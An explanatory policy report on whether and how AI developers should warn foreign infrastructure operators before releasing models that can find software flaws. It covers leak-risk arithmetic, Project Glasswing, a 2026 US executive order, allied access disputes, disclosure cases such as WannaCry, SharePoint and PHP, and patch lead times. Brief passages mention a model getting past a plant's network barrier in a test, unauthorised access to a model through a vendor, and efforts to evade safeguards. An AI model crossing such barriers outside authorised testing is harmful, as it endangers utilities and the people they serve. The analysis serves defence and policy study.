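If the software's maker is warned of an unpatched flaw, it can write a patch that protects all its customers, while a bank can protect only itself. Warning each extra bank therefore adds a little protection but also another way the news could leak, through a careless employee, a hacked mailbox or a government that wants the flaw for its own spies.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If n recipients each have the same chance p of leaking the secret, independently of one another, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table applies this formula to three groups, using two invented values of p.

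| Group | Recipients | Chance of a leak if p is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a leak if p is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April 2026 | about 50 | 5% | 39% |
| One CERT per country | about 130 | 12% | 73% |
| Project Glasswing, after June 2026 | about 200 | 18% | 87% |

Much of the disagreement is about p, the chance that any one recipient leaks the warning. If p is one in a thousand, telling every national CERT is a modest risk, but if it is one in a hundred, the secret will probably get out. Using a single figure is a simplification, because some recipients are more likely to leak than others, and a secret is more likely to get out over six months than over a week.

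Supporters add that telling a water utility about a zero-day in its pump controller achieves nothing if no engineer there can change the settings, and it raises the risk that attackers will learn of the flaw and use it against other owners of that controller.

### Differential access

The same reasoning applies to access to the models themselves. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) uses the term "differential access" for shaping who can use AI systems with advanced cyber abilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The proposal is partly an objection to refusing everyone access. Developers tend to ask how criminals could misuse a capability and seldom check whether important defenders could use it safely. If developers refuse everyone, defenders fall behind adversaries who steal a model, build one or download an open-weight one.

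On this view, the stronger the model, the fewer people should get it. Developers would promote weak capabilities widely, manage access to stronger ones, and deny the most dangerous to all but a few defenders. They would decide by rating the model in each area on AISI's scale, which runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-funded state), and using its highest score.

Managed access sorts defenders into tiers. Makers of operating systems, large security vendors and software suppliers would get the full model with few safeguards, because they can use it well, guard it well and protect many others. Smaller security firms and vetted researchers would get a restricted version that might, for instance, write a sample exploit for a flaw but not plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else would get the ordinary model with its safeguards on. Developers could give more defenders access as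 existing flaws are fixed.

These tiers depend on skill, security and importance, not nationality. A German maker of industrial controllers would belong in the top tier. *Asymmetry by Design* also acknowledges that chosen defenders become targets and that tiers can widen the gap between rich and poor organisations. Water utilities, schools and hospitals are attractive to attackers and often can't afford even basic security.

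One of its example schemes would suit foreign operators fairly well. A developer or government with a very powerful model would keep it in-house, use it to attack organisations that ask for a test, and show them the weaknesses it found. The operators would never handle the model, so they could leak only their own results. However, an operator such as a Kenyan water utility would have to let another country's testers into its network.

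### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on the same day that Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, according to The Washington Times (2026).

The order first has the National Security Agency (NSA) decide, by a classified test, which models have cyber abilities strong enough to make them "covered frontier models". It then tells several agencies to design a voluntary framework for those models. Under the framework, a developer could:

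- ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access.

The 30 days come before the partners' access, so the government gets the model first, the partners second and the public last. The length of the partners' access before public release is unspecified. Operators outside the partner group have no guaranteed notice.

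An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Industry representatives objected that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. That objection would apply at least as strongly to a waiting period for the benefit of foreigners. Under the signed order, the framework also cannot be read as a licence or a compulsory check before release, and the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

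Trump also told the Treasury to set up a clearing house for software flaws within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. Companies would join voluntarily. The clearing house would coordinate the search for flaws so that participants don't all scan the same code. It would also confirm the flaws they find and decide which to fix first and how to distribute the patches.

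### What the order leaves out

The order does not mention foreign operators, allies or other governments. It doesn't exclude them either, because it never defines "trusted partners", as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of such partners. A French power company could be one if a developer and the US government both agreed.

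The passage on who should get help suggests that this was not the aim. Agencies are to make it easier for operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" to get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These operators would be poor candidates for the short list, since they have few engineers and weak security. Trump included them because they are American. A large bank in Frankfurt that could guard the model far better has no equivalent promise. A government may reasonably look after its own hospitals first, but that is a different principle from choosing whoever is best able to fix flaws and keep secrets.

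The clearing house, named Gold Eagle, opened in July, and the White House (2026) announcement describes it as the work of open-source software partners and "American critical infrastructure companies". Open-source programs are used worldwide, so foreign operators will benefit from patches to these programs. They would benefit less where Gold Eagle has to choose what to fix first, because a flaw in a controller that only Asian and African utilities use would presumably wait behind a flaw in a controller used in Texas.

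A central store of unpatched flaws concentrates secret information in one place, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the sensitive model details and threat data could attract attackers. When Gold Eagle opened, it was still unclear how companies would join or how it would protect what they submitted, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). This risk should most concern those who want to warn only a few partners because secrets leak.

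### Who picks the partners

Before July, Anthropic and OpenAI chose who received their most powerful models, though the White House could object. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had begun to decide which organisations got access. One of them expected future releases to need explicit approval for each partner. In the same report, a White House official denied this and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts can be partly true, because a company that has just seen the government take a competitor's model off the market may find a request hard to refuse.

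CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration finished its voluntary framework at the start of August, but that the official who confirmed this gave no details. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described a place in the trusted-partner programme as one of the most sought-after things in corporate America. If American companies could not work out how the list operated, a foreign operator such as a utility in Lisbon had little chance of applying.

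### Allies ask for a place

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration's export directive barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, discussed exemptions from the ban when they met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. The exemptions would cover a limited number of "trusted partners", according to three diplomatic sources in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The partners could be countries or companies, and would use the models to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China.

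French president Emmanuel Macron argued that wider access was in Washington's own interest, because nobody would buy American AI that could be switched off at any moment. He expected progress within weeks, Stargardter reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The leaders' formal commitments were more modest. The G7 asked its cyber expert group to improve information sharing on frontier models "as appropriate", and asked finance ministers and central bank governors to look at what the models could mean for the financial system. Neither request sets a deadline for informing operators.

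The government lifted the ban on 30 June and Glasswing continued to expand, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access, according to *Trump puts allies on notice* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a repost of an Axios report. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how, by the July summit in Ankara, Washington was in effect deciding which NATO members could use the most capable cyber models.

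Britain's experience shows how quickly trust can change. In September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI saw them, "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). This may be why AISI got no early look at Mythos 5.1. By 11 October the administration had dropped its request, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Britain is a member of the Five Eyes and had arguably the best testers outside the United States, and its secrecy and skill had not changed in those weeks.

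### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June, 76 days after the Mythos announcement, six officials from the five countries signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They were the heads of the Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber agencies and two Americans, from CISA and the NSA. They expected that within months frontier models would exceed what industry was prepared for.

The agencies advised company leaders to connect fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, replace unsupported equipment, limit who can log in to critical systems and rehearse for a breach. They said none of these measures was new. They did not name a model, describe a flaw or offer anyone early access.

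The five governments routinely share secrets with one another, yet they published this capability warning for anyone to read, including their adversaries. Since even such close partners saw no reason to keep it to themselves, the argument for secrecy has to rest on warnings about particular flaws and on access to the models.

The statement would have been more useful earlier. Utilities in Peru and Canada could read it on the same day, but by then Anthropic had already put a Mythos-class model on general sale and the US government had taken it off the market.

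### Do secrets get out?

The best-known embargo of recent years covered Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws in most of the world's computers that let one program read another's passwords. A Google researcher reported them to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The group that knew grew to include the big operating-system and cloud companies, and a US House committee later questioned Amazon, AMD, Apple, Arm, Google, Intel and Microsoft about the embargo. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but outsiders noticed odd changes in the Linux kernel's public code and the news site The Register worked out much of the story. The companies published on 3 January instead.

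The flaws stayed secret for seven months, until work on the fixes revealed them. Nobody has shown that attackers used them in that time. But several research teams found Meltdown independently, so the recipients' silence could not have kept it hidden forever.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news. Intel explained to Congress that it had seen no sign of attacks. CERT/CC had no advance notice either, and it first advised people to replace their processors but soon withdrew that advice. The companies had chosen whom to tell based on who could help fix the flaws. This kept the secret fairly well, but it left out the people whose job was to advise everyone else.

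The SharePoint case of 2025 supports the other side. SharePoint is Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. In May, a researcher demonstrated an attack on it at a hacking contest in Berlin and handed over the details privately. Microsoft gives dozens of security companies advance notice of patches so that they can update their own products. It notified these partners on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. The first attacks came on 7 July, a day before the patch. The patch was incomplete, and by late July the Dutch firm Eye Security had counted at least 400 victims. Microsoft attributed much of the activity to groups linked to China.

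Dustin Childs, whose team at Trend Micro had run the contest, thought a leak from the programme was the most likely explanation, but this remains a suspicion. Attackers knew from the contest that SharePoint could be broken, and a skilled team might have worked out how by itself. In August, Microsoft responded by sending a written description instead of sample attack code to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. This seems a better rule than excluding partners whose countries are not allies, because it addresses the legal requirement that might lead a recipient to pass the information on.

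Microsoft's programme also provides a rough estimate of how often partners leak. It began in 2008 and had completed about 200 monthly rounds of patches by July 2025. In that time Microsoft expelled one Chinese firm for breaking its confidentiality agreement, in 2012, and suspected leaks in 2021 and 2025. Counting all three as leaks, and assuming only 50 partners, gives three leaks in 10,000 chances, or 0.03% per partner per round. At that rate, a warning to 130 CERTs would leak about 4% of the time. The estimate excludes unnoticed leaks, and partners usually had to keep quiet only for days, so the risk for a longer embargo could be several times higher.

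In October 2026 news of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, leaked early. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the emergency fixes, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but had no reports of mass exploitation. The leak forced everyone to hurry, but it also served as a warning, and some site owners took precautions they would not otherwise have taken.

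Anthropic had vetted its partners carefully, but someone gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of its vendors. This was a different kind of leak, because it exposed the tool itself. The number of organisations on an access list therefore understates the risk, since each has its own contractors. This is a strong argument for limiting how many organisations get early access, because a stolen model would let attackers keep finding new flaws, whereas a leaked warning is no longer useful to them once the patch is installed.

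### The systems that everyone shares

Countries outside the circle of trusted partners object that it leaves out organisations whose failure would hurt its members. In April, Germany's central bank asked for wider access to Mythos. At Evian, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen gave the reason: "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected." If attackers stop a large bank in Frankfurt from making payments, the banks in New York that expect its money are short of funds the same day.

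According to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, France extended the point beyond banks, arguing that withholding the models from allies was itself a danger because governments needed them to protect energy, water, communications and health networks. Matthew Ferren, a former U.S. Defense Department official, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that the restrictions were also undermining the United States' own cybersecurity.

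Defenders of the short list reply that the Frankfurt bank gets the patch on the same day as the New York bank. Adding the Frankfurt bank to the list would let it take precautions a few weeks earlier, but would slightly increase everyone's risk from a leak. Allies are also easier to hold to their promises, because their courts enforce contracts and their police cooperate.

The reply works for common software but not for programs that operators wrote in-house, where the operator needs a strong model or a tester who has one. It also doesn't justify using alliances to decide whom to warn. Intel told Alibaba and the secret didn't get out, while Anthropic's leak came through one of its own vendors. The decision should depend on whether the recipient can fix something that others depend on, how well it guards secrets and whether its government can force it to hand them over. These criteria would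 exclude some allies and include some countries outside every alliance.

Selecting partners by function would still exclude most small countries from early access. Their best hope is that the software maker, the in-house testing service or a neighbour with a good CERT is willing to help.

### What would settle it

Whether to warn another country's CERT depends on p, the chance that the CERT leaks the warning, and q, the chance that attackers find the flaw themselves before the patch is ready. The warning protects that country if attackers find the flaw, but a leak exposes everyone. If an early warning fully protected the systems it reached, telling the CERT would be worthwhile whenever the country's share of the affected systems was larger than p divided by q.

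With the 0.03% leak rate from Microsoft's programme and a one-in-ten chance (q) that attackers find the flaw, a country qualifies for a warning if it has more than 0.3% of the affected systems. Germany would easily pass that threshold for most software, but a small country often wouldn't. If q rose to one in two, the threshold would fall to 0.06%. As more attackers get models that can search code as well as Mythos does, q should rise and the case for a short list should weaken. A higher leak rate would strengthen that case. At a 1% leak rate, even with q at one in two, only countries with more than 2% of the affected systems would qualify.

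Nobody publishes the figures needed to estimate the risk of leaks properly. For each embargo, a coordinator such as CERT/CC or Gold Eagle could record how many organisations knew, how long they had to keep quiet, and whether the news got out early. It would need to count software makers, security vendors, CERTs, governments and operators separately, because the risk may differ greatly between them. To trace a leak, coordinators could give each recipient a slightly different text. To tell a leak from an independent discovery, they could compare the date of each notice with the date of the first attack on decoy servers, though a single attack soon after a notice would prove little.

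Project Glasswing is probably the best place to start testing whether warning more organisations leads to more attacks. Its membership roughly quadrupled in a single step, and Anthropic knows when each member joined and which flaws it learned about. If attacks on unpatched flaws became no more common after the expansion, the fear of warning many organisations would look exaggerated, at least when those organisations are vetted. If attacks rose soon after the new members joined, and mainly on flaws those members knew about, Anthropic would have good reason to stop adding members and offer foreign operators tests instead.

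## The view that no separate duty is needed

Some people doubt that a warning protects the operators who receive it, which would make it unimportant who is on the list of trusted partners. They argue that a hospital in Lyon is safe if its software is up to date and its network well defended, whether or not anyone in California warned it before releasing a model. In their view, software makers supply the patches and existing rules require the defences, so a legal duty to warn would add paperwork without making anyone safer.

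### The case against a new duty

Patches reach countries that are not on any list of partners. Anthropic (2026) reports a serious flaw in DHIS2, free software that health ministries in dozens of countries, many of them poor, use to store health data. Once its developers publish a fix, all of those ministries can install it, although no African country is known to have joined Project Glasswing. Some laws also promote patching. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products to supply security updates, and the EU's NIS2 directive requires governments to make essential services manage the flaws in their systems.

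A public announcement also reaches everyone at once, so no one has to decide whom to warn or keep the warning secret. Anthropic described what Claude Mythos could do on 7 April 2026 and released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June. No law required this, yet it gave every operator with an internet connection 63 days' notice, more than most proposals for a legal duty would guarantee. However, OpenAI gave no such notice before GPT-5.5, so without a legal duty, whether operators are warned depends on which company is ahead.

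Operators may also pay less attention to warnings as they receive more of them. Between April and December 2026 a British phone company could have received four official warnings about AI and hacking: the ministers' open letter, Ofcom's letter, the Five Eyes statement and the NCSC's notice after the Zero Energy test. All four gave much the same advice, and the Five Eyes agencies said that none of theirs was new. Nobody has measured whether the fourth warning got less attention than the first. But the maintainers of open-source software, who receive far more alarms, are under strain. Anthropic reported in May that some had asked it to slow down. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by November the team behind curl, a data-transfer program that many other programs rely on, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from one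 of Anthropic's scanning tools and confirmed six, all of low severity.

Finally, a duty to warn could delay tools that defenders need. In the first three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for companies, its users patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code with Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. If the law had made Anthropic wait 30 days before selling that model, those flaws would have stayed open for longer. This argument works against a waiting period but not against notice, because a developer can write to national CERTs while it is still testing a model and release it on the planned date.

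Some sceptics also think developers exaggerate the danger. Bruce Schneier, the security writer who called the Mythos launch a publicity exercise, denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has tracked 442 published flaws that Anthropic or its partners found, and attackers are known to have used two. These figures are limited evidence that the danger is small, because the people with access to Mythos were mostly defenders and the 442 exclude the thousands of flaws that Anthropic has not yet made public.

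### What financial authorities chose

People act on this view more often than they argue for it, and the clearest example comes from finance. Crisanto and colleagues reviewed how authorities in eleven jurisdictions responded to Mythos and found that most had reinforced existing rules on cyber risk instead of writing new ones for AI. The authorities reasoned that banks still need the same defences but have to put them in place faster.

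These authorities supervise banks, so they could tell banks to patch faster but could not order Anthropic to write to foreign utilities. They did not reject a duty to warn. Crisanto and colleagues want banks, supervisors, cyber agencies and technology companies to share information faster. Their finding supports the claim that operators need no new kind of defence, but it is little help in deciding whether developers should tell operators when to hurry.

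The ESRB is less confident in the existing rules, and concluded in July that no fully effective framework exists for the added risk. Banks rank flaws by severity and fix the worst first, which stops working when most flaws are severe. A bank then has to choose between patching fast, which may crash a payment system, and testing properly, which leaves a known flaw unpatched in the meantime.

### WannaCry

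If warnings and patches are enough, operators that have both should be safe. England's National Health Service (NHS) had both in 2017.

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft published a patch for a flaw in Windows file sharing. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted online an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had built to exploit the flaw. On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, a program that used the tool to spread between computers, scrambled their files and demanded a ransom. By then, operators had had 59 days to install the patch, and the attack tool had been public for 28 days.

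The WannaCry cyber attack hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. A security researcher found a way to switch it off on the evening of the attack, but it had already disrupted more than a third of NHS trusts, the local bodies that run England's hospitals. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,500 appointments, including 139 for possible cancer, and five hospitals had to turn ambulances away, according to STV News' *Basic IT security 'could have prevented' NHS cyber attack*.

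The trusts had received repeated warnings. In 2014 the government told them in writing to plan for retiring Windows XP and other outdated programs by spring 2015. The National Audit Office found that NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, sent critical alerts in March and April 2017 telling them to install the patch. Yet every infected organisation was running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows. Most of the machines, according to The Herald, ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the typical victim could have installed a free patch at any time in the previous eight weeks. Only the XP machines had no patch, because Microsoft did not release one for them until after the attack.

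NHS Digital had inspected 88 of the 236 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it had no power to make them fix anything. The health department had no formal way to check whether trusts had acted on the alerts. Better management of the firewalls between trusts and the internet would have stopped the infection even on unpatched machines, according to HFMA's *Cyber attack hit more than a third of trusts*.

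WannaCry is good evidence for the view that a new duty would achieve little. Before the attack, NHS trusts received early alerts from a national body they knew, with exact instructions on what to install. A capability warning from an American AI company would have been vaguer. The trusts lacked staff, working firewalls and somebody who could order them to act. But nearly two-thirds of trusts were unaffected, and nobody knows how many of them the alerts protected, because the Department of Health kept no record of who had followed them.

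### Attackers no longer take two months

Attackers now move much faster than in 2017. On 17 July 2026 WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, published an emergency patch for a flaw that let anyone take over a standard site without a password. The first attacks came about 90 minutes later, according to University of Texas RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). The researchers who found the flaw used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) reports that the work took about ten hours and $25 of computing. The flaw was the first of its kind in WordPress's core program in almost a decade.

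| Flaw | Patch published | Attacks | Time operators had to patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows (WannaCry) | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 59 days |
| SharePoint | 8 July 2025 | From 7 July 2025 | None |
| WordPress | 17 July 2026 | Same day | About 90 minutes |
| PHP | 21 October 2026 | Same day | Less than a day |

These are famous emergencies, and most flaws are never attacked, but attackers concentrate on flaws like these. Verizon's figures, which Crisanto and colleagues cite, show that intruders first got in through a software flaw in 31% of breaches and through stolen passwords in 13%. This was the first time that software flaws had ranked first. Over the same period, the share of the most urgent flaws that organisations fully fixed fell to about a quarter.

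Both sides can use these numbers. If operators can't patch in 90 minutes, a rule that relies on patches leaves them exposed for weeks after each patch comes out. Advance warning of a patch would help only if operators could do something useful before it arrived.

### How many Glasswing findings have been fixed

The view also assumes that software makers will fix what AI finds. Project Glasswing is the largest test of this assumption so far. Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The May figures come from Anthropic's first update and Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from the current count.

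| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The maintainers have become faster, but their queue has tripled. Most of the possible flaws have not reached them yet. Outside security firms have to confirm many of the findings first. By November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 94% of those to be real. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average.

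The number of fixes is in dispute. Anthropic also publishes a ledger with an entry for each finding, and VulnCheck found only 217 entries marked as fixed, as *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported. The two records already disagreed in September, when the ledger listed 202 fixes and Anthropic's other count was 421. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, suspected that Anthropic was compiling the ledger with AI and not checking it enough. He also found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% of them that high. Some findings will therefore turn out not to need an urgent fix, though even the higher count of fixes covers only one in eight of the flaws reported.

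Companies that scan their own code do better, because they need nobody's permission to change it. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. By October, Glasswing's partners and Anthropic's own scans had found more than 134,000 confirmed flaws, over 33,000 of them serious, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic thinks the real figure is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

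A hospital that waits for patches is waiting for thousands that do not exist yet, and each patch protects it only once installed. Until then, the hospital has to rely on its general defences, which a capability warning is meant to improve. However, warning the hospital wouldn't make volunteer maintainers work any faster. Money and staff for maintainers would probably help operators abroad more than warnings would.

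### Why industrial control systems patch slowest

Power stations, waterworks and factories run on controllers, small computers that open valves, start pumps and trip circuit breakers. Updating their software is harder than updating an office laptop, because restarting a controller stops the process it controls, and many plants do that only during a planned outage. A plant with one outage a year will wait six months on average for its next chance to install a patch, even if everyone does their job perfectly.

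Before a utility installs a patch, the controller's manufacturer has to test and approve it, and the plant may have to repeat its safety checks. Few utilities own a spare copy of their control system to practise on. If an update fails at an unstaffed pumping station, an engineer has to drive there. Many controllers stay in service for twenty years or more, long after the manufacturer has stopped writing patches for them.

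Anthropic's list of open-source findings includes a serious flaw in open62541, free software that lets industrial machines exchange data. Once its developers write and publish a fix, attackers can read it the same day, but each manufacturer that built the software into its products must add the fix to them, and each plant must then wait for an outage to install it.

Plants make up for this by keeping controllers off the internet and the office network. Mythos Preview got past such a barrier in some runs of AISI's Cooling Tower test. A plant can strengthen the barrier without waiting for a particular patch, so it can start as soon as it hears that attackers are getting better at crossing it. Notice is therefore more useful to a power station than to a web shop, provided it comes early enough.

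### A worked example on lead time

Suppose three operators must each catch up on missed patches, replace unsupported machines and block access to their controllers from the internet. A bank's web team needs 30 days, a hospital needs 90, and a power station that must wait for a planned outage needs 180. A developer then releases a model that can break into networks like theirs.

The example rests on four assumptions:

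- Each operator starts on the day it hears about the model and is safe once it has finished.
- Attackers strike on the first day that they can use such a model.
- With no notice, or with 30 days' notice, attackers get the ability on release day, because somebody finds a way around the model's safeguards.
- In the open-weight case the safeguards hold, so attackers have to wait until somebody publishes an equally capable model that anyone can download. Operators start work on release day.

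The first three cases are simplifications, and the preparation times are invented. Only the wait in the last case comes from measurement. In July AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months (about 120 to 210 days) behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. An operator that needs D days to prepare and has L days before attackers strike is exposed for D − L days, or not at all if L is at least as large as D.

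| Operator | No notice (L = 0) | 30 days' notice (L = 30) | Open-weight lag of 4 months (L = 120) | Open-weight lag of 7 months (L = 210) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's web team, 30 days | Exposed for 30 days | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Hospital, 90 days | Exposed for 90 days | Exposed for 60 days | Protected | Protected |
| Power station, 180 days | Exposed for 180 days | Exposed for 150 days | Exposed for 60 days | Protected |

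If safeguards hold, an announcement on release day is enough for the bank and the hospital, so a legal duty to warn earlier would change nothing for them. This result most favors opponents of the duty. But with a four-month lag, 30 days' notice would cut the power station's exposure from 60 days to 30.

If safeguards fail, 30 days' notice protects only the bank, which was nearly ready anyway. A developer would have to warn the power station six months ahead to protect it by notice alone. That is the longest wait in the International Law Commission's articles, and about as long as open-weight developers need to catch up. Similarly, the WannaCry attack came 59 days after the patch, so an operator that needed 30 days to install it was safe, while one that needed 90 was a month too late.

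The lag is uncertain, and AISI did not offer its estimate as a forecast. A later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the best open-weight model yet at hacking but still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A longer lag would protect the power station, but an attacker who steals a closed model, or gains access to one through a partner's supplier as somebody did with Mythos, does not have to wait.

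Safeguards therefore deserve much of the attention. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a set of hacking tasks in October, the safeguards blocked every task for ordinary users, while a vetted team with permission to attack test systems completed 34 of 50. That result covers one model and one set of tasks, and people who want to get around safeguards keep trying.

### The PHP emergency

Operators had very little warning of two critical PHP flaws in October 2026. On the evening of 20 October, PHP's maintainers announced that they would soon publish fixes and told users to prepare. News of the flaws had leaked, so they could not wait, and they published the fixes the next day. Before the announcement, Wiz, one of the security companies that had found the flaws, had been working with the PHP team and OpenAI to check the patch and estimate how many sites it would affect.

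Cyber agencies in the EU, Germany, Japan, Australia, Britain and the Netherlands passed on the warning overnight. Several governments took websites offline before a patch existed, according to *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026). Nintendo shut down some services, and Greig links to a notice from Charité, Berlin's university hospital. *Websites shut down globally after AI finds flaw* (Eadicicco and Ziady, 2026) reports that governments and companies around the world were racing to make repairs. Wikipedia and the Internet Archive were among the largest sites affected, according to TechRadar's *Which major websites have been hit by the PHP security crisis?*.

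Other operators relied on their suppliers. Krebs (2026) reported in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that Cloudflare switched on rules to block the attack at 3:02 a.m. UTC. This gave its customers some protection while their own staff were asleep. Attackers were trying to use the flaws that day, but the security firm watchTowr had not seen anyone succeed, and there were no reports of mass attacks five days later.

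A warning can be useful even without a patch. The operators who shut down their sites had no fix to install and only a general description of the danger, but a few hours' notice was enough because taking a website offline takes minutes. A hospital can do without its public website for a day, but it can't switch off intensive care, and a grid operator can't cut off a city's power while it waits for a patch.

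The fixes also covered only PHP 8.2 and later, and Joviane Jardim of the Swedish security firm Detectify estimated that roughly half of all PHP websites run older versions. Jardim thought that nobody was watching most of those sites. Their owners would have missed a warning from an AI developer just as they missed the one from PHP. For everyone else, Jardim said, the question was "do you know where all your PHP is running?" An operator that knew could finish the work in an afternoon, though it also had more than 1,400 Microsoft flaws to patch that month, according to Krebs.

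This episode supports the view that no separate duty is needed. Researchers used AI to find the flaws and told the people who could fix them, and the public warning went out through channels that long predate Mythos. No AI company had to contact a foreign operator. But PHP has an active security team, and the flaws came two at a time. With thousands of findings still waiting for review, the same channels could not handle an emergency like this every week.

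### Comparing warned and unwarned operators

A comparison of two similar groups of operators facing the same flaw, one warned and one not, could replace most of this argument. Researchers led by a University of Michigan team made such a comparison in 2014 after the discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that had been in the news worldwide. They found networks that were still vulnerable weeks later, wrote to a random half of the operators first, and scanned the internet to see who patched. About 40% of the operators that got a message patched, against 27% of the others.

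That is a large effect for an email, and it counts against the claim that public notice is enough, since all of these operators could have read about Heartbleed in the newspapers. But 60% of those who received a personal message still did nothing. Also, the experiment tested warnings about a vulnerability that already had a patch, and a capability warning gives operators much less to act on.

A similar test of capability warnings would be inexpensive. Before the next major release, a developer could give national CERTs a short notice, and the CERTs could pass it directly to half of their waterworks and hospitals, chosen at random, a month before the rest. Everyone would still see the public announcement. External scans on release day could then show which group had fewer machines exposed to the internet, and the CERTs could count break-ins over the following six months. Any effect would show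 up sooner in the scans, because break-ins are rare and victims often hide them.

If warned and unwarned operators looked the same on release day, governments would do better to spend the money on engineers and on the volunteers who write patches. A gap as large as the one after Heartbleed would justify requiring developers to send the notice. The results should be separated by type of operator, because a notice that helps a bank's web team within a month might do nothing for a power station that cannot update its controllers until spring.

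## How export controls affect warnings

Export controls could make it harder for a developer to warn foreign operators. Governments restrict exports of technology that armies and spies could use, and since 2013 some of these restrictions have covered hacking tools. For several years security researchers feared that they would need a licence to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its own product. In June 2026 the US government went further and required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two newest models.

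### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary group of 42 states, founded in 1996, that coordinate their export controls on weapons and on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The United States, Japan, Russia and most of Europe belong to it, but China does not. The members decide the list of controlled items by consensus, and each then writes the list into its own law.

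In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement, added items connected with "intrusion software" to their control list. They defined this as software that evades a computer's security monitoring or defeats its protections, and then takes or changes data or makes the machine run someone else's commands. Researchers had found surveillance programs from European companies on the devices of activists in countries such as Bahrain, and the members wanted sales of such programs to require government approval.

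They listed the systems used to build, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the "technology", meaning know-how, for developing it. They did not list the software itself, because that would have caught anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop. The control on know-how caused the trouble, because a researcher who reports a flaw often explains how to exploit it. Without that explanation, the maker may not believe that the flaw is serious.

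### The 2015 draft rule and the 2017 exemptions

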